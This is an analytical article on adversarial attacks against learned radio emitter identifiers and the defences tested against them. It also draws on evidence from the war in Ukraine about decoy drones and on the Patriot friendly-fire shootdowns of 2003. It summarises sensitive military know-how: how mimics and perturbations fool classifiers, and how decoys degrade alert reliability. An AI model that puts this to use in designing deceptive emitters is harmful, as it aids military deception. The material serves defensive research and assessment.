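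The most general objection is that agile emitters also defeat fixed libraries, as wartime reserve modes always have, and do not need to learn to do so. A learned identifier that recognises the hardware behind unfamiliar settings would therefore leave its user less exposed than a library does.

This objection is convincing for emitters meant only to avoid recognition, but less so for those meant to pass as something harmless. If a model can't label a signal "unknown", a learning emitter can search for new signals that the model classifies as harmless. AI on both sides is therefore most likely to add risk when such a model controls an automatic jammer, because the emitter could use the jammer's quick, visible responses to guide its search.

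## Experiments on defences

Researchers have tried to protect learned identifiers by training them on attacks, cleaning the signal first, allowing the answer "unknown" and checking claimed identities. Most of these defences improved accuracy, but in most tests the attacker did not know about the defence.

A defence changes the system under attack, so an informed attacker would compute new perturbations for it. Researchers who compute perturbations for the unprotected model and then switch the defence on learn only that the old perturbations no longer work. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, observe that stronger attacks have often bypassed newly proposed defences. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) is one of the few radio studies to attack the defended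 network with full knowledge of it, to show the worst case. A real enemy may know less, but military equipment stays in service for years and some of it gets captured, so relying on a defence staying secret would be risky.

### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the defender adds perturbed signals to the training data and labels them with the correct emitter. The standard formulation, by Madry and colleagues, is

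$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} J\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part finds, for each signal $x$ from emitter $y$, the perturbation $\delta$ no larger than $\varepsilon$ that increases the model's error $J$ the most. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average error on these worst cases. The worst perturbation depends on $\theta$, so the defender must keep recomputing it as the model changes. This takes a lot of computation, but it lets the model train against attacks on its current parameters.

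Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler tested a simpler version on a network that recognises eleven modulations. They trained the network on clean signals, computed one-step perturbations for it, and retrained it on an equal mix of clean and perturbed signals. Retraining helped only when the attack was about as strong as the perturbations used in training. Against much weaker attacks, the retrained network did worse than the original. They therefore added a second network that estimates the strength of the perturbation and passes the signal to a classifier trained for that strength. The second network picked the correct level out of four 72% of the time, and its errors were usually only one level off.

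The strongest attack reduced the original network's accuracy to about 10% when signals were well above the noise. The two-step defence raised it to about 60%, which the paper's abstract reports as an improvement of "up to 50%". The abstract also describes the attacker as having perfect knowledge of the defender, but in the paper's account of the defence, the attacker steals the network before the defender retrains it, and so knows a network that is no longer in use. An attacker that knew about the defence would compute perturbations for the retrained classifiers, or try to make the strength estimator choose the wrong one.

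The strongest attack also used a large perturbation. According to the paper, a perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.002$ is about 10 decibels below the signal. The perturbation's power grows with the square of $\varepsilon$, so at the strongest setting, 0.005, that power is roughly 60% of the signal's.

The defence lowered accuracy somewhat on unattacked signals, especially noisy ones, and the estimator mistook 31% of unattacked signals for attacked ones. The defence also worked poorly against a kind of attack it had not been trained on. When the researchers trained it on one-step perturbations and tested it on DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the classification, accuracy rose by only 8%. Training on DeepFool itself brought accuracy to 57% at high signal strength, but a defender can't know in advance which method an enemy will use.

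Karahan and Battal cite a fingerprinting experiment in which adversarial training raised accuracy from 55% to 85.59% under an attack at −32 decibels. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) provides better evidence that adversarial training can withstand an informed attacker, as it reports white-box attacks on several defended modulation classifiers. A new variant of adversarial training was about 13% more accurate than the standard form under a projected gradient descent attack whose perturbation had a tenth of the noise's power.

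Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer, even if the attacker knows about the defence. But an attacker can exceed that size by transmitting more power, and Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler consider these defences of limited use for radio because it is hard to set a meaningful bound on the attacker's perturbation.

### Cleaning the signal first

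A defender can also leave the classifier alone and try to remove the perturbation before the signal reaches it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, trained a network on mixtures of clean signals and random noise:

$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,n$$

Here $x$ is the clean signal, $n$ is the noise, and $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean). The network learns to recover $x$ from $x_t$. In use, the defender gives it the received signal and a value of $t$, and it treats any perturbation as noise to remove. A lower $t$ cleans more aggressively but also damages the signal. With 24 modulations and no attack, accuracy was 80.39% at $t = 0.9$, 70% at 0.85 and 37.69% at 0.7.

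At 0.85, the denoiser outperformed a classifier adversarially trained on projected gradient descent, especially against attacks that the classifier had not been trained on. Against the strongest settings of DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy was 60 to 61% with the denoiser and 30 to 32% with adversarial training. Training the denoiser took 1.21 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training, because it did not require computing attacks. Accuracy on clean signals was also about 10% higher with the denoiser, in relative terms.

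However, the paper reports no attack computed against the denoiser and classifier together, and its results suggest that the perturbations were aimed at the classifier alone. At $t = 0.7$, accuracy was slightly higher under the weakest version of projected gradient descent (38.97%) than with no attack (37.69%). An attack on the combined system should not improve its accuracy. An attacker who knew about the denoiser would compute the gradient of the error through both networks, which should be fairly easy because the denoiser processes each signal in a single pass. The comparison with adversarial training may therefore look quite different against such an attacker.

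### Where "unknown" begins

A confidence threshold rejected few of the attacker's frames in the six-radio experiment. Open-set methods can instead measure how far a signal is from every known emitter, but it is difficult to choose the distance beyond which a signal should be treated as unknown.

Many of them use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of rare floods. It shows that the largest values drawn from many different distributions follow one of a few shapes, so a defender doesn't need to know the whole distribution to estimate its edge. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025), a paper on industrial faults, sets out a procedure that works equally well for emitters. The defender averages the features of an emitter's correctly classified training signals to find its centre and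 measures each signal's distance from that centre. It then fits a curve called a Weibull distribution to only the largest distances. A new signal at distance $d$ gets a rejection probability of

$$R(d) = 1 - e^{-(d/\lambda)^k}$$

where $\lambda$ and $k$ come from the fit. With $\lambda = 2$ and $k = 4$, for example, a signal at distance 1.5 has a rejection probability of 27% and one at distance 2.5 has 91%. A widely used method called OpenMax moves that share of the emitter's score to an extra class, "unknown". If the second signal scored 8 for its best match, 7.3 would go to "unknown" and 0.7 would remain.

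The defender still has to choose how many of the largest distances to include in the fit. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), which applies OpenMax to drone signals, describes this choice as a trade-off between accuracy on known emitters and accuracy on unknown ones.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer*, measured this trade-off with ten legitimate LoRa transmitters and five rogue ones. (Several of them also worked on the LoRa attacks described earlier.) Their own method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal's features and tries to rebuild them. It learns to do this for legitimate devices only, so a large error suggests a rogue. They compared methods by equal error rate, which is the error rate when the threshold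 is set so that the system misses rogues as often as it rejects legitimate devices:

| Signal above noise | Autoencoder | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| Over 40 dB | 0.2–4.8% | 7.8–50.1% |
| 20–30 dB | 17–38.6% | 20.9–45.9% |
| 10–20 dB | 35.1–50.8% | 23.1–60.8% |

The ranges cover the five rogues, and guessing would give 50%. OpenMax failed completely on one rogue even with a very strong signal, so fitting a curve to extreme distances does not guarantee a good boundary. At 20 to 30 decibels, the autoencoder also had more trouble with rogues that were the same models as legitimate devices. An air force would face the same problem with a newly built radar of a familiar type.

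Even the best result at 20 to 30 decibels would be hard to use where unknown emitters are rare. Suppose a receiver picks up 1,000 signals from known emitters and 10 from unknown ones, and both error rates are 17%. It would flag about 8 of the unknown signals and 170 of the known ones, so 95% of its "unknown" warnings would be false. Raising the threshold would reduce the false warnings, but the receiver would misidentify more new threats as known emitters.

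For radar, the most relevant recent study is by Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, with funding from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their classifier assigns part of its belief to each type of pulse and can leave the rest unassigned to represent uncertainty. It gives no answer when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. On synthetic radar pulses with noise a hundred times as powerful as the signal, withholding these answers improved recall on the remaining pulses by up to 46%. The tests varied the noise, so they do not show how the classifier would respond to a deceptive emitter.

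The same classifier can learn new pulse types without changing the parameters it uses for old ones. This might limit the harm if an enemy transmits misleading signals while a system is retraining, since the signals could corrupt the parameters for the new type but not those for earlier types.

An informed attacker would try to place its signal close to the centre of a known emitter's features, where open-set methods detect nothing unusual. The rogue devices in Ma and colleagues' experiment were ordinary transmitters that did not imitate known emitters in this way. Open-set recognition is therefore better suited to catching new emitters and wartime reserve modes than to catching mimics. An enemy could also transmit many odd but harmless signals until the operators tired of false warnings and raised the threshold.

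### Checking a claimed identity

Identity verification compares a signal only with its claimed emitter and rejects a poor match. Reising, Tyler and colleagues tested verification in *Improved RF Fingerprint-based Identity Verification*, using the mimics from the earlier experiment with eight Wi-Fi adapters. Two models of radio each imitated all eight adapters in three ways (replay, autoencoder and generative network), for a total of 48 attacks. The signals were 9 decibels above the noise.

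The researchers added a matched filter, which compares the received signal with a copy of the waveform it should contain. Its response is the known waveform $s$ reversed in time, with the sign of its imaginary part flipped:

$$h(t) = s^*(T-t), \qquad 0 \le t \le T$$

where $T$ is the waveform's length. No other linear filter makes a known waveform stand out more from random noise. Every Wi-Fi transmission starts with the same sequence, so the defender knows what to compare it with. After filtering, the system measures the fingerprint, and a separate classifier for each adapter decides whether to accept it.

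With the filter, the system verified all eight authorised adapters at least 90% of the time and rejected 45 of the 48 mimicry attacks. The researchers counted a mimic as rejected if it passed no more than 10% of the time, and these 45 each passed at most 7% of the time. If attempts were independent, a mimic that passed 7% of the time would have about an even chance of getting in at least once in ten tries. This is a problem for a network login, but an EW receiver that picks up hundreds of pulses could base one decision on all of them.

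The filter's contribution was modest. The detailed results imply that the system already rejected 42 of the 48 attacks without it, though the paper's conclusion gives 39 of 40. The filter stopped all five attacks that had succeeded with the more expensive radio, but it made the system more vulnerable when the cheaper radio imitated adapter two. Replay then succeeded 22.7% of the time instead of 14.5%, and the other two methods, which had stayed within the limit without the filter, succeeded 44.4% and 47.2% of the time. Reising and colleagues suggest that the filter may have made the mimic's fingerprint more similar to that adapter's.

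The mimics had trained on unfiltered signals, so the experiment did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about the filter. The opening sequence of a Wi-Fi transmission is public, so such an attacker could easily include the same filter in its own training. A military defender would also have to infer a hostile radar's identity from a library match, because the radar doesn't transmit its identity. For example, the defender could check whether an apparent airport radar is the one at that airport. If the radar keeps changing its waveform, the defender also has no fixed copy to filter with.

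In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) trained a generative adversarial network to remove the fingerprint that an attacker's radio adds to forged Iridium satellite messages. They then used the network's discriminator, the part that learns to spot forgeries, as a defence. It could detect spoofing and replay even from transmitters it had never encountered. It needed training data from only one genuine transmitter, which would help a defender with few recordings.

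This detector was at least trained against an opponent that adapted to it, but an attacker who obtained a copy could still train a new generator against it. Smailes and colleagues recommend using other protections alongside fingerprinting. They also found that when a system updates its stored examples, an attacker who can alter them a little at a time can move them towards the fingerprint of the attacker's own radio until the system accepts that radio as genuine.

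### Removing the channel and the message

Training only on the opening sequence, as Madhow advised, keeps a network from learning the message. To keep it from learning the room, Ma and colleagues divide each column of the spectrogram by the one before it. If $H(f)$ is the effect of the path at frequency $f$ and $G_t(f)$ is the transmitted signal at time $t$, then

$$\frac{X_{t+1}(f)}{X_t(f)} \approx \frac{H(f)\,G_{t+1}(f)}{H(f)\,G_t(f)} = \frac{G_{t+1}(f)}{G_t(f)}$$

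The path's effect cancels because the path hardly changes in the microseconds between columns. Noise does change, so the method works less well on weak signals. Ma and colleagues recovered some of the loss by combining two spectrograms, one with finer detail in time and one with finer detail in frequency. When the signal was 15 decibels above the noise, the combination was about 10% more accurate than either spectrogram alone.

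The division should cancel any constant effect of the transmitter's own filters along with the effect of the path. This could make some radars much harder to identify, since the units in White and colleagues' experiment differed most at the edges of their filters.

Removing channel effects also does little against deliberate attacks. In the earlier LoRa study, perturbations defeated networks that already used spectrograms with channel effects removed. Removal may even help a mimic, because the network can no longer use the mimic's position to detect it.

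Hybrid models go further by building the physics into the identifier. The designer writes equations for the amplifier, the oscillator and the path, and the network estimates the unknown values in them instead of using any pattern that separates two transmitters. In one version, called deep unfolding, each layer of the network carries out one step of solving the equations. An analyst can check whether the estimates are physically plausible, and a perturbation that matches no possible hardware fault should leave a large remainder that the equations don't explain.

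An informed attacker can use the same equations. The mimic in *Replicating the Signature* built its forgeries from eight estimated hardware imperfections, so its signals would look plausible to a hybrid that relied on those eight. A hybrid that also modelled the power amplifier would be harder to fool, especially for radar. Few published studies have tested hybrids against deliberate deception, so it is too early to say how much protection hybrids offer.

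### Cross-checks and independent errors

All these defences rely on the same received signal. A cross-check brings in other evidence, but its value depends on whether it fails at the same times as the identifier. If the two have error rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the probability that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_A\,p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and both are wrong 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, it is 10%, and the second check adds nothing.

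A deliberate attack can make otherwise unrelated errors coincide. In Xing and colleagues' simulation of jamming, perturbations computed for one network fooled the others 67% of the time on average. If an attack fools an identifier 90% of the time and a second network fails in 67% of those cases, both are wrong 60% of the time. If the second check were instead a different kind of sensor, unaffected by the attack and wrong 2% of the time, both would be wrong only 1.8% of the time.

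Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler averaged the outputs of six similar networks, three using the waveform and three using its frequencies. Under a weak attack, with signals well above the noise, this combination's accuracy was nearly 50%, compared with over 60% for their two-step defence.

A conventional library run in parallel should be a better check on a learned identifier, because small perturbations don't affect a library match. It could serve as one of the guardrails that Hiles and Ahmad call for on learned models. But a radar that copies another's parameters would fool the library and perhaps the network too. Both also depend on the same receiver and pulse sorting, so a mistake there would affect both.

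Direction and location are harder to fake because they depend on where the emitter is. A radar can imitate an airport radar's signal perfectly and still be in the wrong place. A bearing accurate to two degrees puts an emitter 100 kilometres away within about 3.5 kilometres to either side, and two receivers far enough apart can locate it where their bearings cross. Motion also helps, since airport radars are stationary. An informed enemy could respond by placing its radar near the one it imitates or on the same line of sight.

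Using several receivers protects best against a separate transmitter that adds a perturbation to another emitter's signal. The two signals travel different paths to each receiver, so a perturbation aligned with the signal at one receiver will usually be misaligned at another. If an emitter adds the perturbation to its own signal, however, the two arrive together at every receiver. Receivers running the same model may then all make the same mistake, and their agreement would give the crew false confidence.

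Radar and optical sensors observe the vehicle instead of its transmission, so perturbing the signal has no effect on them. Cloud, distance and camouflage limit these sensors, and a decoy vehicle carrying a transmitter could deceive both the camera and the identifier. Published trials that use these sensors to check a learned identifier against emitters built to deceive it are hard to find, so the argument for such checks rests mainly on physics.

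A crew also needs a rule for when the checks disagree. If two checks each labelled signals "hostile" or "harmless" and made independent errors 10% of the time, they would disagree on 18% of signals. If the crew treats an emitter as hostile when either check labels it hostile, it will miss few threats but raise more false alarms. If the crew requires both checks to label it hostile, an enemy can avoid being treated as hostile by fooling just one.

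## Evidence from war and from fielded equipment

Deception is routine in the war in Ukraine, but documented cases of an enemy fooling a learned emitter identifier are hard to find, there or in any other war. The well-documented deceptions and mistakes involved radar echoes, people, or rules that engineers wrote by hand. They still give an idea of what an enemy gains from a false identification and how far crews trust their equipment's labels.

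### Decoys that imitate an echo

Since 2022 Russia has attacked Ukraine with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that can carry a warhead hundreds of kilometres. Since August 2024 it has also sent decoys, mainly the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Ukrainian military intelligence says the Parodiya is much smaller than a Shahed but has a Luneburg lens that makes it look like one on radar (Ukrainska Pravda, *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine says Russia deploys decoy drones with foreign-made details*, 2024). The lens is a ball that focuses an incoming radar wave onto a reflector on its far side, which sends the wave back the way it came, so a small drone can return as strong an echo as a large one.

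The lens transmits nothing, so these decoys deceive radars but not emitter identifiers. In Ukrinform's *AP*, Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, describes an incoming drone as "just a point on the radar" with a speed, a direction and an altitude, and says his force cannot identify it in flight. A learned model that receives only those three values can't tell an armed drone from a decoy if the values are the same for both. It would need other evidence, such as a camera image.

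*Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (Romanenko, 2025) reports that Ukrainian intelligence estimated about half of the more than 2,000 drones Russia launched in October 2024 were decoys, and that Ihnat gave the same share in February 2025. The best figures come from *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026), which uses the approximate counts of armed drones that Ukrainian officials began publishing in September 2025. Decoys made up 42% of launches in October, 38% in November and 40% in December, when Russia launched 5,131 drones. The decoy share tends to be higher in mass attacks. About 300 of 653 drones were armed on the night of December 5, compared with 80% in some small attacks.

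Anokhin's table also lists armed drones for January to August 2025, but these numbers are simply 59% of each month's total, so they can't show whether the share changed. If crews can't tell the drones apart in flight, the official counts must come from wreckage and damage or from rough estimates. Many are round numbers such as 300 or 400, so differences of a few percentage points between months probably mean little.

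For 2026, Militarnyi's *OSINT* gives a share of 30 to 40% in May, and Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives 35 to 40% for large attacks up to July. The mix has changed since then, as Rozouvan (2026) reported in August in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*. In one week of late November, Ukraine shot down 77% of the jet drones and neutralised 91% of the others, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. The remainder was 255 jets and about 70 other drones, which implies totals of roughly 1,100 and 800. Frontliner puts the jets' top speed at 500 kilometres per hour, which a propeller-driven foam decoy can hardly match. Unless Russia builds jet decoys, speed gives radar operators a simple way to pick out these armed drones.

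It is harder to establish how much the decoys help the armed drones get through. In the four December attacks with more than 450 drones that Anokhin lists, 8 to 20% of the armed drones hit something. In some attacks with only 100 to 200 drones, 70 to 80% did. The lower hit rates may not count against the decoys, because the large attacks often went deep into Ukraine, which gave the defenders more time. Anokhin also thinks their main purpose was to exhaust the air defences so that the accompanying missiles could get through, which drone hit rates don't measure.

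### When it pays to tell a decoy from a drone

Frontliner prices a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000, but CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimates only $35,000 for a Shahed. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) puts the cost of a Western surface-to-air missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars and that of Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone at about $2,500.

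These prices determine how much a good identifier would be worth. Counting only money, and assuming that an interceptor always hits, a defender should shoot when

$$p\,D > C$$

where $p$ is the probability that the drone is armed, $D$ is the damage an armed drone would do and $C$ is the cost of the interceptor. Suppose the damage would be $1 million. With a $500,000 missile, the defender saves money by ignoring any drone that is more likely to be a decoy than not. With a $2,500 interceptor, the defender should shoot unless the chance that the drone is armed is below 0.25%. A model's answer of "decoy" would have to be right more than 99.75% of the time before the crew could act on it.

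Cheap interceptors, if there are enough of them, therefore remove much of the benefit of deception without improving identification. Russia has also made decoys risky to ignore. Some decoys carry explosives, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*, and Militarnyi reports that others carry reconnaissance equipment or help to locate Ukrainian radars. An Associated Press investigation, carried in ABC News' *Operation False Target*, described a Russian plan to hide a small number of especially deadly drones among many decoys.

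Other deceptions are visual. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Russia put real air-to-air missiles on a few Shaheds in late 2025 and later fitted mock-ups to others. Ukraine also flies decoys. In Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them*, Ukrainian sources say that armed drones can slip past while the Russians reload. The Snake Island Institute reports that drone operators respond to realistic decoys on the ground by comparing several sensors, watching how a target behaves and checking databases.

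### A false radio call at Kotlyne

Maurin gives a first-hand account of deception by radio. In January 2025, Maurin was in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, where nobody knew whether Ukrainian or Russian troops held a trench at nearby Kotlyne. Ukrainian soldiers were due to occupy it the next day. Knowing that the Russians were listening, Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to check the trench, which revealed that the Russians held it.

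The account comes from one participant, and only the timing suggests that the call caused the search. That link is plausible, but it would show people believing a false message, not a learned identifier being deceived. The radio was Ukrainian, so identifying its owner correctly would not have exposed the trick. A bearing on the signal might have, since the call came from the command post, not the trench.

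Maurin also argues that armies should aim deception at the enemy's whole automated chain of sensors and classifiers. A new fake signature might fool a classifier until the enemy trains the classifier on confirmed examples, and even a rejected decoy might use up analysts' attention. Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", and describes these consequences as hypotheses. Maurin has a commercial interest in the idea as the founder of Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys that reproduce the signatures of military units.

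Other recent claims about deceived AI in war are similarly tentative. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports on mannequins in trenches that an AI system could mistake for soldiers, but this would be an error in image recognition rather than emitter identification. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) reasonably argues that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy, but it does not report an attack on an emitter identifier.

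### Drones that change or drop their control links

Radio identification matters more directly for drones with a control link, which a detector can pick up and try to recognise. Russia has changed these links repeatedly. *From Shahed to Geran*, by the Washington think tank CSIS (2026), traces the Russian version of the Shahed. The original followed a programmed route by satellite and inertial navigation, so it needed no control link. In November 2023, a drone appeared with two antennas, a power bank and a 4G modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin. CSIS suggests that students may have built it.

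Anokhin noted that by December 2025 a growing share of these drones carried cameras and radio modems that let an operator change their course in flight. Frontliner reports that newer drones use mesh modems, which pass messages from drone to drone and make the link harder to jam. *From Molniya to Shahed*, in the Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* for January 2026, covers Russia's expanding use of drones controlled through Starlink, the commercial satellite network.

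Each change of link also changes the signal a detector must find. A 4G modem transmits in the same bands and format as a mobile phone, mostly below 3 gigahertz. A Starlink terminal transmits at about 14 gigahertz, in a narrow beam aimed at the sky, and Ukrainian forces use the same terminals. In both cases, correctly identifying the type of signal would not be enough to show that it came from a Russian drone. Location and movement would be better clues, since a transmitter crossing the front line at 180 kilometres per hour is unlikely to be a phone.

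A drone controlled through an optical fibre has no radio control link, so improving a radio identifier cannot help against it. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, one Russian source said that developers had attached 40 kilometres of fibre to a Molniya, a cheap attack drone, making it immune to jamming. The Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov noted that the cable reduces the drone's range and the size of its warhead.

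The best-known upgrade of the Russian Shahed is a satellite navigation antenna with up to 16 elements, which let the drone cancel jamming from several directions. The antenna only receives, so the upgrade doesn't change what a detector picks up and has little to do with identification. A Ukrainian Air Force official said in early 2026 that electronic warfare still neutralised nearly half of these drones in some night attacks.

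People made all these changes between flights. CSIS describes factories that tried out improvised modifications in combat, standardised those that worked and dropped the rest, in a cycle of weeks instead of years. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes the same pattern in the air war, where Russia changes its drones and tactics whenever Ukraine expands its defences against one threat. An emitter that learned during a mission could adapt faster, but Russia has kept Ukraine responding to new changes without one.

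### How quickly defenders catch up

Published figures on how quickly makers of drone detectors in Ukraine update them are hard to find. The best official figures for comparable work are the US Air Force's reprogramming targets, which range from 24 hours to about 18 months, but little public evidence shows how often the service meets them. In 2024, Colonel Josh Koslov, then head of the Air Force's spectrum warfare wing, called for less focus on major weapon systems and more on the data they use (O'Reilly, 2024, *US adversaries have ‘formidable’ electronic warfare tools, officials warn*).

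Delays in detecting a change can matter more than delays in releasing the update. Suppose an enemy changes its drones' signals every eight weeks. A defender who updates every 18 months will miss nine or ten changes between updates. A defender who takes a week to notice and confirm each change and another day to release the update will be out of date for 8 days out of every 56, or 14% of the time. Halving the release time to 12 hours would only reduce this to 13%, while noticing and confirming the change in two days instead of seven would reduce it to 5%.

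Manufacturers now offer detectors meant to notice unfamiliar signals on their own. The Australian company DroneShield announced one, RfAI-3, in 2026. According to Military Embedded Systems' *Radio-frequency counter-drone engine detects uncataloged emissions*, the company says it designed RfAI-3 to identify both known and previously uncatalogued drone emissions. This vendor claim about a design goal is not evidence of performance in the field.

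To judge the claim, a buyer would need to know how often ordinary signals set off an alarm. In a town with thousands of phones and Wi-Fi routers, a detector that reacts to everything unfamiliar would find every new drone, but it would raise too many false alarms to be useful. A buyer would also want to test it against an enemy who makes a drone's signal resemble a phone's. The experiments with open-set recognition suggest that this test would be harder.

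### Two aircraft that Patriot shot down

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot, a US air defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. These shootdowns are the clearest publicly documented example of the harm a false identification can cause, although they involved neither enemy deception nor a learned model.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the accident. On March 22, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. Its flight path met the criteria that engineers had programmed into Patriot's computer for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The crew's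 display showed a missile coming straight at them.

Patriot's crew had other ways to catch the error, but these failed too. The battery sent the coded query used to identify friendly aircraft, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

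The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which Patriot misclassified as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report, notes that tests before the two accidents had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Its developers did not fully fix the problem, and the operators' training did not cover it. Crews instead learned to react quickly and to trust the system "without question".

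A learned identifier could make this problem worse. After the Tornado accident, the investigators could read the programmed criteria and say that they should have been tighter. A neural network has no such criteria to read, so an operator would find it even harder to know when to doubt its answer, and an investigator might not be able to identify which feature of the signal caused the mistake.

A third incident is more relevant to emitter identification. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that the pilot of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system. A warning receiver that mislabelled the battery's radar could cause such a mistake, but the board's public summary does not give the cause.

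The board also reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the period, while Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. The two shootdowns amount to about one wrong shot per 20,000 missions, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements in which US Patriot units fired. Even a very low error rate can produce a large share of wrong shots when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

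### What decoys do to a good identifier

An enemy can exploit the same arithmetic on purpose. Imagine a receiver that picks up 100 emitters, of which two are real threats. Its identifier flags 98% of threats and 2% of everything else. It will flag 1.96 threats and 1.96 harmless emitters on average, so half of its alerts are true. Now the enemy adds some decoys. If there are $T$ threats, $H$ harmless emitters and $K$ decoys, and the identifier flags them at rates $t$, $h$ and $k$, the share of alerts that are true is

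$$\frac{tT}{tT + hH + kK}$$

With ten decoys, the result depends on how many of them the identifier accepts as threats:

| Decoys | Share accepted | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.96 | 1.96 | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.96 | 1.96 | 40% |
| 10 | 50% | 6.96 | 1.96 | 22% |
| 10 | 100% | 11.96 | 1.96 | 14% |

The numbers are made up, but they show that an enemy can make an identifier much less useful without hiding any threats. The identifier still flags 98% of real threats, so a test without decoys would give it the same excellent score as before. The decoys only have to fool the identifier half the time, which does not require AI or a computed perturbation. Simply copying a radar's frequency and pulse interval might be enough, and might also work against a library.

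The crew could respond by raising the threshold for an alert. Suppose this cuts the share of decoys accepted as threats from 50% to 20% and halves the other false alerts, but also lowers the share of real threats flagged from 98% to 80%. Now 35% of alerts are true instead of 22%, but the receiver misses 20% of threats instead of 2%. The decoys have caused this increase in missed threats even though the identifier now rejects 80% of them.

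In Ukraine, most of the incoming drones are armed and even the decoys are hostile, so crews can sensibly shoot at everything. A crew that hears mostly harmless emitters can't do that without attacking civilian radars or friendly forces, so it depends much more on identification. Patriot's crews had been trained to believe their displays, and a crew trained that way would waste weapons on decoys. A crew that has learned to expect false alerts might instead ignore a real one.

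### How much silence in the record means

The Tornado case is well documented largely because an ally shot the aircraft down, so British investigators had its data recorder, its wreckage, and witnesses from both forces. Even so, the Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and according to its summary, there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents.

A successful deception by an enemy leaves much less to investigate. A pilot who mistakes a missile radar for an airport's may die without knowing why, or fly home unaware of the mistake. An analyst who confuses two radars may never find out. A force that discovers a deception has good reason to keep it secret, since publishing it would tell the enemy what worked. The enemy also has a reason to stay silent, because disclosure might lead the victim to retrain its model.

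From published counts of lost drones alone, an outsider can't tell whether a drone was jammed or was a decoy that had served its purpose. Ukraine reports some drones as "lost", meaning neither shot down nor known to have hit anything, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) counts them separately. According to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, the Institute for the Study of War attributed such losses to Ukrainian electronic warfare. But a decoy that ran out of fuel over a field could also be counted as lost.

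A short calculation shows how little silence proves. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that an enemy has deceived learned identifiers $n$ times or never, and that each deception has an independent 5% chance of becoming public. If nothing has become public, the probability that the deceptions happened is

$$\frac{0.95^n}{0.95^n + 1}$$

If the chances of disclosure were independent, silence would lower the probability of one deception only from 50% to 49%, but it would lower the probability of ten from 50% to 37% and of a hundred to less than 1%. The chances are not independent, because a single secrecy rule can hide every case at once, so silence is weaker evidence against widespread deception than this calculation implies.

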